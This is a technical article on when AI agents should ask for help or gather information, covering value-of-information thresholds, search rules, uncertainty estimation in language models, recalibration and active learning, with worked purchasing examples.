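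*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, under plausible theories of how such agents should choose. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Skyrms points out that an agent that applied the theorem repeatedly, always accepting more free information, would never act if more were always available.

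### A threshold for asking

When every mistake costs the same and help is always right, the formula reduces to a threshold on the agent's chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and help costs *c*. An agent with chance *p* of being right unaided expects:

- *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* if it answers alone
- 1 − *c* if it gets help

Help is better when:

*p* < 1 − *c*/(1 + *L*)

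With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.9, so an agent should ask if it is 85% likely to be right but not if it is 95% likely. Higher stakes raise the threshold, to 0.98 when *L* = 9. Less reliable help lowers it. If the helper is right with probability *r* and the agent adopts the helper's answer, the agent should ask when *p* < *r* − *c*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 1 again, a helper who is right 90% of the time lowers the threshold to 0.8.

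Suppose a demonstrator's chance of being right is below the 0.9 threshold on 5% of questions, and she asks on exactly those. An agent that copies her rate of asking also asks on 5%, but it is below the threshold on 30%, where its chance of being right is only 0.5. Even if it asks only within that 30%, it fails to ask on another 25% of questions where it should. On each of those it expects 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points instead of the 0.8 it would expect from asking. The average loss is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 points per question.

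Raising the agent's rate of asking to 30% might not help. The table assumes that the agent is always right on the other 70% of questions, and compares each policy with asking exactly when help is worthwhile.

| Policy | Points lost per question |
| --- | --- |
| Never ask | 0.24 |
| Ask on 5%, all of them questions that need it | 0.20 |
| Ask on 30%, chosen at random | 0.21 |
| Always ask | 0.14 |

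An agent that asks at the right overall rate but chooses when to ask at random does slightly worse than one that asks far too rarely but about questions it needs help with. If an agent can't tell which questions those are, it does best here by asking every time. Estimating *p* is a separate problem.

In the reverse case, the demonstrator falls below the threshold on 30% of questions and the agent on 5%. By copying her, the agent asks needlessly on 25%. If it would have been right on all of those without help, it loses 0.2 points on each, or an average of 0.05 per question overall. If it would have been right on 95% of them, the help prevents some mistakes and the average loss falls to 0.025 per question.

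In this example, asking too little loses at least four times as many points as asking too much. A needless question loses at most *c*, while failing to ask a needed one can lose up to 1 + *L* − *c*, which is 1.8 points here. When *c* is high, though, asking too much can be the worse mistake. With *c* = 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.55, and an agent with an even chance of being right loses only 0.1 points by not asking, while a needless question loses 0.9.

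### Why uncertainty alone is the wrong trigger

The threshold works because the example has only one kind of mistake and every answer from the helper prevents it. In general, an agent can be very unsure of a fact that doesn't affect what it should do. Suppose a new supplier offers the lowest price and delivers in three days. The agent still has no idea whether the plant can wait eight weeks or only two, but it should order from the new supplier either way, so asking is worth nothing.

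Researchers often measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no matter is highest, at 1 bit, when the chances are even. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its *expected information gain*, meaning how much it can be expected to reduce entropy:

information gain of *q* = H(*b*) − Σ P(*y*) H(*b_y*), where H(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*θ*) log₂ *b*(*θ*)

Unlike the value of information, this formula contains no payoffs. The next table uses the original two suppliers and varies the chance that the plant can wait. The manager's answer removes all the uncertainty, so the information gain equals the entropy.

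| Chance that the plant can wait | Best supplier without asking | Information gain | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Next cheapest | 1 bit | $100 |
| 83.3% | Tie | 0.65 bits | $167 |
| 95% | Cheapest | 0.29 bits | $50 |
| 99% | Cheapest | 0.08 bits | $10 |

Asking is worth most when neither supplier looks better to the agent, which happens at 83.3%. At 50%, the agent is less sure about the limit but surer which supplier to choose. An agent that asked only near 50% would therefore miss the case where asking is worth most. At 95%, it would accept a 5% chance of losing $1,000 to avoid a question that might cost a few dollars of the manager's time.

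Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that information gain leaves out the reward for the task and the burden of asking, so it can favour questions irrelevant to the task. Dong and colleagues similarly object that fixed confidence thresholds don't reflect how much is at stake and need separate tuning for each task. Both groups have built language-model agents that estimate the value of information instead.

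Information gain is still useful when an agent is collecting facts for decisions it can't yet foresee, because the agent can compute it without knowing the payoffs. It also measures partial progress. The 80% reliable order has a gain of 0.28 bits although its value on its own is zero, and that information can become useful if the agent reads a second order.

### Several questions in a row

Suppose the agent can read two old orders, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both show eight weeks, the probability that the plant can wait is 94%, and choosing the cheapest supplier is worth about $129. This happens 34% of the time, so reading both orders is worth $44, although reading either one alone is worth nothing.

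An agent that looks only one step ahead will never read the first order. If reading an order costs $10, the agent would do better to read one, then read the other if the first shows eight weeks. This plan costs $15 on average and leaves a profit of $29.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information is not *submodular*. A measure is submodular if each new observation helps less the more one already has. For such a measure, picking the best next observation each time reaches at least about 63% of the best possible score. The value of information lacks this guarantee because an agent may need several observations before it changes its action.

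A question may also be useful only because it shows where to look next. Suppose a request for seals doesn't name the plant, and half the company's plants can wait. Learning the plant's name leaves the chance that it can wait at 50%, so the name by itself is worth nothing, and its expected information gain about the delivery limit is zero. But the agent needs the name to find the right file. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a medical example, in which one test gives no information about the patient's disease but shows which of the other tests will be informative. That test's value is positive only when the calculation looks two steps ahead instead of one.

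An agent can rarely consider every sequence of questions and answers before choosing what to ask first. If it has time for three of ten possible questions, it could ask them in 720 different sequences, and the best second question may depend on the first answer. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that designers of expert systems therefore usually assumed the system would make only one more observation before acting. The paper proposes a shortcut, based on the statistics of large samples, that estimates the value of a whole set of tests without working through every sequence of results.

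*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* considers a choice among many options that look identical beforehand. When only a few measurements are possible, it is often better to ignore some options completely and study the rest properly than to spread the measurements evenly.

An agent also needs to know when to stop gathering evidence. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for a single yes-or-no question. The investigator updates the odds with each piece of evidence and stops when they pass an upper or a lower limit. Limits of 19 to 1 in either direction keep both kinds of error to about 5%. Each old order that lists eight weeks multiplies the odds that the plant can wait by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each one that lists two weeks divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, the agent stops when one kind of order leads by three, because a lead of two gives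 only 16 to 1. The limits don't have to be symmetrical. A stopped production line costs far more than $200, so the agent should demand more evidence before it orders from the cheapest supplier than before it pays for fast delivery.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied a different problem, in which someone has several closed boxes, pays to open each one, and can keep only the best prize found. His example has two technologies that would do the same job:

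- Alpha costs 15 to investigate and takes one period. It saves 100 or 55, with equal chances.
- Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It saves 240 with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing.

With interest at 10% per period, it is better to investigate omega first, even though investigating omega alone is worth only 19.7 and investigating alpha alone is worth 55.5. A plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for one that starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, there is no need to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available.

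Weitzman found a simple rule that gives the best order. Each box has a *reservation price* *z*, which is the prize one would need to have in hand already to be indifferent about opening the box. Leaving delay aside, *z* solves:

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

where *c* is the cost of opening the box and *x* is the unknown prize. One opens the box with the highest *z* first and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the *z* of every closed box. With delay included, *z* is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. Bad outcomes below *z* don't affect it, so the rule favours long shots early on.

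If several sources might contain the same information, the agent should first search the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Suppose the plant's limit has a 40% chance of being in the emails, which cost 2 to search, and a 30% chance of being in the order history, which costs 1. The agent should start with the order history, because its chance of success per unit of cost is 30%, compared with 20% for the emails.

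The rule assumes that the contents of the boxes are independent, which often isn't true of documents. It also assumes that one must open a box before taking it, but a buyer can order from a supplier without checking its delivery time. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes a case with three boxes in which the rule fails if boxes can be taken unopened, because the best order for opening the second and third depends on what was in the first.

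### Human costs and human confidence

A demonstrator may follow these rules perfectly and still set a bad example, because her reasons to avoid asking differ from the agent's. Weitzman notes that the cost of looking for a job presumably includes "a psychic component", and the same is true of asking a manager a basic question. In the threshold example, suppose a question loses the company 0.2 points and embarrasses the employee by another 0.4. She asks only when her chance of being right is below 0.7, but the company would want her to ask whenever it is below 0.9. An agent that copies her learns to guess when its chance is between 0.7 and 0.9, although it has no embarrassment to avoid.

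The effort needed to get information also affects whether it is worth getting. A person may need ten minutes to search an archive that an agent can search in seconds, so the agent should often search more than a person with the same knowledge. But a question to a manager takes up the same amount of the manager's time whether a person or an agent asks it.

People also can't observe their own chance of being right, so they go by how confident they feel. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, using payoffs in the same proportions as the threshold example. Participants saw eight coloured shapes for a fifth of a second and judged whether their average colour was closer to red or blue. A right answer earned 5 points and a wrong one lost 5. For 1 point, they could see an easier version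 before giving their final answer. A right answer scored 10 points more than a wrong one, so a second look was worth taking if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

Desender and colleagues recorded brain activity from the 15 people in the final analysis and trained a program to distinguish high from low confidence. The same program could predict, on other trials, whether a person would ask to look again. Both sets included only trials where the first answer was right, so the program wasn't just detecting mistakes. In an earlier experiment they describe, people sought more information in conditions that lowered their confidence, even though their accuracy was the same.

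How often a demonstrator asks therefore partly reflects what she thinks she knows, which may differ from what she actually knows. *Thinking without knowing* reviews evidence that consumers who thought they knew more were less likely to use a website about mortgages and home-buying, and spent less time there when they did. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that little direct evidence shows how distorted confidence changes people's searching, though one would expect underconfident people to search too much and overconfident people too little.

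People may prefer to seek information about what is already familiar rather than what they know least about. In an experiment in *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour*, participants chose to look up names for previously studied faces more often than for new faces. The average difference was about 28 percentage points, though individuals varied widely.

People who know a little can also ask less than people who know nothing or people who know a lot. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* reports an experiment in which participants diagnosed diseases with no relevant knowledge, after a brief introduction or after longer study. Those given the brief introduction sought further information 15 percentage points less often than those with no knowledge and 22 points less often than those who had studied longer. If buyers behave the same way, an agent trained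 on the logs of people a few weeks into the job could learn to ask less than one trained on the logs of complete beginners.

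## How an agent can estimate what it does not know

The threshold for asking depends on *p*, the agent's chance of being right without help. A developer can measure *p* by having the agent attempt tasks with known answers several times each, without tools. An agent in deployment has no answer key, so it needs a signal it can compute from the task itself. Researchers mostly use four: the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, agreement among its repeated answers, its stated confidence, and classifiers that read its internal activity.

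### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes. Suppose an agent has to say what a pump seal is made of and writes "nitrile rubber", with a probability of 0.6 for the first word and 0.95 for the second. Multiplying them gives the whole answer a probability of 0.57. This takes no extra computing, but the probabilities are not available from many commercial models.

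The result measures how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely they are to be true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a long answer scores lower whether or not it is right, because more numbers below 1 are multiplied together. Averaging over the tokens reduces this problem without removing it. The score also drops when the same answer can be worded in several ways. If the model might equally have written "NBR", another name for the same rubber, each name gets only part of the probability.

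A variant gives the model the question with its own proposed answer and measures the probability that it would call the answer "True". Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, on models that are now several generations old. According to Lin and colleagues, Kadavath's team found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted, but that later training on human preferences could make them overconfident.

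### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question again may produce a different answer. Suppose the agent answers the question about the seal ten times:

| Answer | Times given |
| --- | --- |
| "EPDM" | 4 |
| "It's EPDM rubber" | 3 |
| "Nitrile" | 2 |
| "Silicone" | 1 |

Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits, but the first two mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning, then applies the usual entropy formula to the groups' shares of the answers. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The shares here are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which give a semantic entropy of 1.16 bits. If the agent had said "EPDM" in ten different ways, the entropy would have been 3.32 bits with each wording counted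 separately, but the semantic entropy would have been zero.

Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. The method is also harder to apply to actions than to answers. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same call to an outside service may return different results on different days. Whether two orders for seals count as the same depends on what the plant needs, which a model that compares the meanings of sentences can't determine.

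### Confidence in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which works even when a developer can see only the model's text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models and had them give a probability for every answer. It scored the models by the *Brier score* (lower is better), which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% scores 0.1875.

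Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, although it was one of the newest.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on knowing one's limits. A model that is right a fraction *a* of the time and always states exactly that fraction scores *a*(1 − *a*). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 with constant confidence, and varying its confidence improved this by 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and varying confidence improved the score by about half, from 0.208 to 0.105. One volunteer is a small sample, but this volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's, even though their Brier scores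 were nearly equal.

Some newer models barely vary their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited agents that answer questions. When given clean evidence, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5%, and got 83% of them right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% for 97 of its 123 answers, and 95% of those were right, compared with 69% of the other 26. A developer could use Fable 5's stated confidence to decide which answers to check, but GPT-5.6-sol's would be little help. A small model that Apple runs on its devices has a worse version of this problem. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that its stated confidence averaged about 99% and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.47).

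Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising its limits. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Fable 5's release, the model came first on a test of factual recall but only 15th on a companion measure of how often models answer wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In another assessment, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. The newer version seems to have become more willing to answer without getting better at telling which answers it knew.

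Stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it, and the same number can mean different things from different models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they had given no factual answer. The median model did so after only 36% of its abstentions. Claude 5 Sonnet mostly reported figures such as 0.95, plausibly its confidence that it was right to abstain. An agent that reports confidence this way and searches only when the figure is below 80% would skip the search after saying that it didn't know.

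Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's confidence. In the self-distillation experiments, student models became more confident after learning to copy a teacher that had access to the answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) instead rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident mistakes. After this training, the model had low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. Developers therefore need to recheck an agent's confidence after fine-tuning it.

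### Probes

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from them, such as whether the model's answer will be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction, but that stated confidence varies along another, almost unrelated direction. The cosine between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. This may partly explain why a model can give "99%" as its confidence every time, even though its activations differ between questions it can and can't answer.

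Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool. Their tasks cover arithmetic, factual knowledge and procedures such as tracing what a program does. They range from easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, to hard ones, such as sums with trillions and questions about invented events.

Each model first answered the tasks without tools. The tasks it failed were labeled as needing a tool, and the rest as not needing one. The labels therefore describe what that particular model could not do on its own.

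The probe takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes:

probability that a tool is needed = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the weights on 900 tasks takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

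On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. AUROC here is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a task the model failed without help than to one it completed without help.

These tasks may have been unusually easy to tell apart, because a long number or a strange name is itself a clue. The probes also did well within each level of difficulty, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.96, so they weren't only recognising the level. But Sun and colleagues say they haven't ruled out surface clues. They also tried one 4-billion-parameter model on six existing sets of search questions, where probes trained on questions from the same set scored between 0.64 and 0.84. A developer should probably expect scores closer to that range in practice.

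They also compared the probe with other signals on this model by letting each one decide when to use a tool. At about 0.76 tool calls per task:

- the probe led to 90.4% accuracy
- asking the model whether it could manage without tools led to 87.1%
- the probability that the model would begin its reply with a tool call led to 85.6%

Stated confidence had so many tied values that three of the five thresholds tested produced identical behaviour. On average across all six models, steering with the probe cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, so the models had contained a useful signal that they weren't using.

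Probes need access to activations, which the developer of a closed model has but its customers usually don't. They also need labelled tasks, though not many. With 90 examples instead of 900, the AUROC was still at least 0.81 for every model.

### Mistakes that the agent repeats

An agent that is firmly wrong may give the same wrong answer every time, which makes its semantic entropy zero. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for about 12% of the false answers an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave on one test, all ten samples were identical.

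Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in four models. They took questions that a model had got wrong, sampled 15 more answers to each, and separated the errors the model repeated every time from those that varied. Then they measured how well each signal distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two sets of questions.

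| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column because Tan and colleagues had picked those errors for their lack of disagreement. The other signals also got worse, which is more informative. The probes held up best, and adding a second probe on another model's activations raised their range to 0.81–0.93.

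Errors that varied across samples became much rarer as models grew, but errors that repeated did not, so repeated sampling would miss a greater share of larger models' errors. The largest model in this count had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current models.

A model can be confidently wrong even when it knows the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined false answers to questions that the model was able to answer correctly, and found that 10% to 40% of these answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

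### Ambiguity and ignorance

If the manager writes "Order a seal for the pump" and the plant has two pumps, the agent should ask which one. If it knows which pump but not the size of the seal, it should search. The agent can't distinguish these two situations using a single uncertainty score.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that the score may also be too high or too low, depending on the kind of question. If a question has many right answers, such as "Name a company that sells pump seals", a model that knows twenty of them spreads its probability across all twenty and appears ignorant. If a question is ambiguous, the model tends to answer only one reading of it, and its uncertainty is then lower than when it gives a wrong answer to a clear question. For example, an agent that assumes the larger pump ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero but may still order the wrong seal.

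*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures the spread among possible readings of a request rather than among the answers. This method detected ambiguity better than comparing answers and took much less computing, since the agent doesn't have to answer a question before finding out that it is unclear.

One can check whether such a method works by clarifying the request and measuring the uncertainty again. If the uncertainty falls sharply once the manager names the pump, the request was probably ambiguous. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) applied this check to its method for sorting questions by the source of the model's uncertainty. Clarification reduced uncertainty most for questions the method had classed as ambiguous and least for those where it had identified missing knowledge as the source.

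### From a ranking to a threshold

Some decisions require only a ranking. If the manager has time for ten questions a day, the agent can ask about the ten cases it is least sure of, and it doesn't matter whether its confidence in them is 40% or 90%. But an agent that compares its confidence with a threshold such as 0.9, and whose threshold changes with the stakes, needs its confidence to match how often it is right.

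*Recalibration* supplies them. The developer runs the agent without help on tasks with known answers that it hasn't trained on, and records how often it is right at each level of confidence. Suppose 300 such tasks give these results:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 92% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

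In the earlier example, where asking for help deducted 0.2 points and a mistake deducted 1, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right was below 0.9. This agent would never ask if it relied on its stated confidence. If it used the recalibrated figures, it would ask in the second and third rows and gain 0.1 and 0.6 points per task there, or 0.23 on average over all three rows. If asking deducted 0.5 points instead, the threshold would fall to 0.75, and the agent should ask only in the third row.

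With 100 tasks in a row, a measured 85% could easily be off by seven points. Developers often fit a smooth curve with one or two adjustable numbers instead, which needs less data. *Temperature scaling* uses one number, *T*:

log(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *T*

where *p* is the original confidence and *p*′ the new one. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and 95% becomes 81%.

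One *T* may not suit every kind of question. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) adjusts a model called Laya and gets values of *T* from 0.94 for one type of question to 2.10 for choices among eleven or more options. It uses some items to fit the thresholds for accepting an answer and others to test them. If a kind of question has no fitted threshold, the program withholds the answer.

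Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original confidence scores don't. For GPT-5.6-sol in the audit above, it would replace "98.5%" with roughly "83%" on nearly every answer, which is accurate on average but doesn't show which answers to check. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit in programming tasks, where recalibrating token probabilities greatly improved Brier scores, but only to about the level achieved by stating the average success rate for every task.

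A confidence signal can also be well calibrated across many questions but poor at separating right from wrong attempts at the same question. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes methods with this weakness. An agent that has drafted three answers and wants to pick one needs a signal that can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

The held-out tasks must also resemble the agent's real work. A table fitted on orders for seals may be wrong for customs forms.

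### Doubt lost between steps

Suppose an agent reads a worn manual and concludes, with 55% confidence, that the old seal is EPDM. It enters "Material: EPDM" in a form that has no field for confidence. In the next step, the agent uses the form to compare suppliers and is 99% sure it has found the cheapest EPDM seal. That may be right, but the order looks much safer than it is because the form doesn't show the doubt about the material.

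In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues named the problem that a near-tie and a firm conclusion produce the same entry in a form, so the next step can't tell them apart from the entry alone. When the researchers passed on a signal of uncertainty with the result, every model they tested became less overconfident.

A confidence score in the form would help, but Shi and colleagues argue that a single number leaves out the reason for the doubt. If the agent is unsure because the manual is hard to read, it should find another copy, but if it is unsure because the plant uses two kinds of seal, it should ask. They propose also passing on some of the model's activations. In a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, activations predicted the model's uncertainty better than a score or a written description did. But uncertainty in this test meant disagreement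 among sampled answers, so the result doesn't show that activations would reveal an error the model repeats every time.

An agent can't simply multiply its confidence in each step to get the chance that the whole task succeeds, even if each confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of a task that needs two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps depend on the same fact, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is 50%. If one succeeds only when the other fails, the true chance is zero. For twenty steps at 95% each, multiplying gives 36%, but the true figure could be anything from 0% to 95%.

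In experiments with simulated household tasks, multiplying the probabilities of success at each step underestimated the agent's reliability, because successes tended to occur together. An agent could instead estimate directly, as it works, whether the whole task will succeed. But across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

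## Choosing which question to ask: active learning

An agent that can estimate the gaps in its knowledge can use those estimates to choose what to learn. In ordinary training, a teacher or developer picks the examples, so the learner may get many examples of what it already knows and none of what it doesn't. In *active learning*, the learner picks the examples and somebody else supplies the answers, or *labels*.

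Suppose a purchasing agent has to learn which of a company's 500 plants can wait eight weeks for pump seals. It has a short description of each plant, and the managers will answer twenty questions in total. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a loop in which the learner scores every unlabelled example, gets a label for the one with the highest score, trains on it and repeats until the budget runs out. Most of the research concerns how to compute the score.

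### Three ways to score a question

The simplest method is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the example whose answer the model is least sure of. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, describe two versions:

- least confidence: pick the *x* with the lowest value of max over *y* of p(*y* | *x*)
- entropy: pick the *x* with the highest value of −Σ p(*y* | *x*) log₂ p(*y* | *x*)

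Here *x* is an example and *y* a possible label. For a yes-or-no question, both versions pick the plant whose probability is closest to 50%.

*Query by committee* trains several models on the same labels and asks about the examples on which they disagree. A common score is the entropy of their votes:

vote entropy = −Σ (V(*y*)/C) log₂ (V(*y*)/C)

where V(*y*) is how many of the C models choose *y*.

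Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced a score that also takes account of how confident each model is. They named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD:

BALD(*x*) = H[average prediction] − average of H[each model's prediction]

The first term is high when the models' combined prediction is uncertain, and the second is high when each model's own prediction is uncertain. BALD therefore favours examples on which the models make confident but conflicting predictions.

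Suppose the agent has two models of the plants and considers them equally likely to be right. Model A predicts from a plant's size and model B from its age. The table gives each model's probability that a plant can wait.

| Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Vote entropy | BALD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | no clear votes | 0 bits |
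| 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 0.09 bits |

In the first row, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is how much information the agent expects to gain about which model is right. The probability that model A is right rises from 50% to 90% if the manager says the plant can wait, and falls to 10% if the manager says it can't. Either way, the agent's uncertainty about which model is right drops from 1 bit to 0.47.

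In the second row, both models give even odds for the plant, perhaps because its staff restock spares at irregular intervals. Any answer fits both models equally well, so it gives no evidence about which is right. Uncertainty sampling rates this question as highly as the first. Houlsby and colleagues point out that selecting by entropy alone can lead a learner to keep querying examples whose labels are mostly noise.

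The last two rows show that a vote ignores how far apart the models' probabilities are. Models at 0.51 and 0.49 vote differently, even though their probabilities are nearly equal. Models at 0.9 and 0.6 vote the same way, but an answer would still give some evidence for one model over the other.

BALD also takes less computation than calculating the information gain directly. The direct method updates the models for every possible answer to every question, so 500 plants with two possible answers each would require 1,000 updates. BALD uses only the current models' predictions. For neural networks, researchers usually get a range of models by training several copies or by randomly switching off parts of one network.

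### Why BALD can ask about the wrong things

BALD measures how much a label reveals about the model, but a developer usually wants good predictions on the cases that will come up. Suppose models A and B disagree only about oil rigs, and the agent will never buy seals for a rig. BALD still scores a question about a rig at 0.53 bits.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large, giving an example in which BALD's score goes to infinity while the information gained about the predictions of interest goes to zero. They also found that BALD gets worse as the pool of data grows, because a bigger pool contains more unusual examples. With 100,000 artificial data points to choose from, BALD did far worse than random selection.

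Their alternative is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG:

EPIG(*x*) = average of (H[*y\** | *x\**] − H[*y\** | *x\**, *x*, *y*])

Here *x\** is a random case of the kind the model will face later, *y\** is its unknown label, and the average is over the later cases and the possible answers *y*. The question about the rig has an EPIG of zero. If instead one model gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1, for the plant in question and for every plant the agent will serve, one answer moves the prediction for the next plant from 50% to 82% or 18%. The EPIG is then 0.32 bits.

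In one test, a model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG clearly beat BALD there, and it beat or matched BALD on three standard datasets with fewer irrelevant examples. EPIG still did well on the digits when the researchers drew the later cases from the pool instead of specifying them. The idea is older than the name EPIG, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to work by David MacKay in 1992.

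*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to tabular models that learn from examples in their input, without changing their weights. For each candidate question, the method adds each possible answer to the input and measures how the model's other predictions change. A question scores zero if no answer would change them. A language-model agent also learns from its input during a task, so a similar calculation should be possible, though nobody in this line of work seems to have tried it on an agent's questions.

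### Imitators that call the demonstrator

Active learning can also work for imitation. The learner acts, and the demonstrator shows it what to do in the situations it gets into, rather than giving it a fixed set of logs to copy.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this helps even when the learner sees everything the demonstrator sees. A learner that errs with probability *ε* per step in the demonstrator's situations can make up to *T*²*ε* mistakes on average over *T* steps, because one mistake may lead to situations that the logs don't cover. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so an imitator that ended up against one had never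 seen how to get past it.

In their method, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the expert labels every situation the learner visits, so no trigger is needed for calling the expert. After each round, the learner retrains on all the labels so far. In a kart-racing game, each round was one lap and produced about 1,000 labels. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. Recording more of the expert's own laps didn't help, because the laps were so alike.

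A person can't label every moment of every lap for long. SafeDAgger, introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), therefore uses the expert only when a second network predicts that the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. The expert then drives and supplies labels. SafeDAgger collected 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labels in three rounds on a driving simulator, after which Zhang and Cho describe the learner's driving as perfect. Ordinary DAgger, trained on the same number of labels picked at random from a larger set, improved more slowly.

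The expert also drove less of the time as the learner improved. When the learner had trained only on the initial demonstrations, the expert had to drive 7% of the time on empty test roads and 11% in traffic.

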